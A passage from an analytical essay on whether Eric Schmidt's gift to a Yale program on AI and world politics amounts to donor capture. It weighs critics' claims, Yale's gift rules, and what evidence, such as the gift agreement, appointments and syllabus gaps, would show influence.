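Still, a name can affect which students apply and which questions seem central. A program on national power might begin with rivalry, while one on international cooperation would probably begin with shared risks and treat rivalry as an obstacle. But the name is poor evidence of what students learn, because the seminar also covers AI governance, ethics and safety.

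### Critics inside the program

The only account of Wittenstein's Zoom call with Wallach is Wallach's. He wrote that Wittenstein was "rightfully proud" of the gift and assured him that critical perspectives were needed to fulfill its goal. Wallach thought this would secure "a minimum of academic integrity" and added, "We'll see." He wrote that he expected less because institutions commonly co-opt and marginalize critical voices, but he gave no examples.

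Wittenstein has kept his word to some extent. The program co-sponsored Luciano Floridi's digital ethics workshop for at least two academic years. But a skeptic could answer that a co-opted critic would run exactly that kind of workshop. The premise is hard to test because no evidence could count in the program's favor if the absence of critics proves that it excludes them and their presence proves that it has absorbed them.

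Gage's later career at Yale raises the same difficulty. She kept her professorship, and in April 2026 she and Adams, who had chaired the gift committee, were co-chairs of a university report on public trust in higher education, according to Insight Into Academia's *Yale Report Calls for Sweeping Reforms to Rebuild Public Trust*. Yale evidently did not sideline its best-known critic of donor influence, though Wallach might say that her role was useful to the university.

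A fairer test would be whether critics hold paid posts in the program, help set its syllabus and feel free to criticize Schmidt's own businesses. The available sources do not cover any of these points.

### Whether the gift amounts to capture

Wallach ended by saying that the technology industry's capture of universities was "nearing completion", but one program cannot show that. The Schmidt gift equals about 0.2 percent of the $7 billion goal of Yale's fundraising campaign, which is too small a share to make the university dependent on Eric Schmidt.

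Wallach's argument is stronger when applied to a single field. He pointed out that humanities programs struggle for money while technology donors readily pay for research that serves their interests. If that happens at many universities, the study of AI and world politics will grow fastest in the areas donors favor, even if nobody is censored. A young scholar will then find more jobs in national competitiveness than in, for example, arms control.

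Yale's new rules would do little to address Wallach's complaint about which programs get to exist. The clause Salovey promised lets faculty decide how to use a gift, but only after the donor and the university have agreed on its purpose. A firm contract might have prevented Brady and Johnson from intervening in a program that had existed for years, but a university can address Wallach's complaint only by paying for other subjects itself or turning down some gifts.

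### What evidence would show influence

The most useful document would be the gift agreement, which is not public. It would show whether the Schmidts have a say in appointments, a seat on an advisory board, a right to reports or a way to stop payment if they dislike the program's direction. A few quiet years are not enough to settle the matter, since Yale left the Grand Strategy program's board of visitors unused for 14 years before Brady invoked it. The controversy at George Mason University in Virginia was also about agreements that gave donors influence over faculty matters. Yale's development office keeps even its records of conversations with donors confidential, according to the Yale Daily News' *The donor game*.

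Appointments could also show donor influence. Under Harvard's gift policy, a donor who endows a professorship does not gain the power to choose who holds it, according to Harvard Magazine's *New Harvard gift policy and more* (2020). At Yale, signs of influence would include a director whom the Schmidts had proposed, or a series of fellows from the SCSP and Schmidt's companies. Wittenstein was already running ISS when Wallach spoke to him about the new gift, so he was not brought in from outside to run the program. The available sources do not list the program's paid staff and fellows or mention an advisory board.

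Avoided topics are harder to detect, because course descriptions rarely list what the teacher left out. The seminar's public outline includes autonomous weapons, the subject closest to Schmidt's present business. None of its seven areas is the political power of technology companies, which someone with Wallach's concerns would want students to examine. This is weak evidence of avoidance, since the subject could easily come up under AI governance. Full reading lists would help, especially from before and after the gift, as would interviews with teachers about whether anyone had discouraged a topic, but neither appears to be public.
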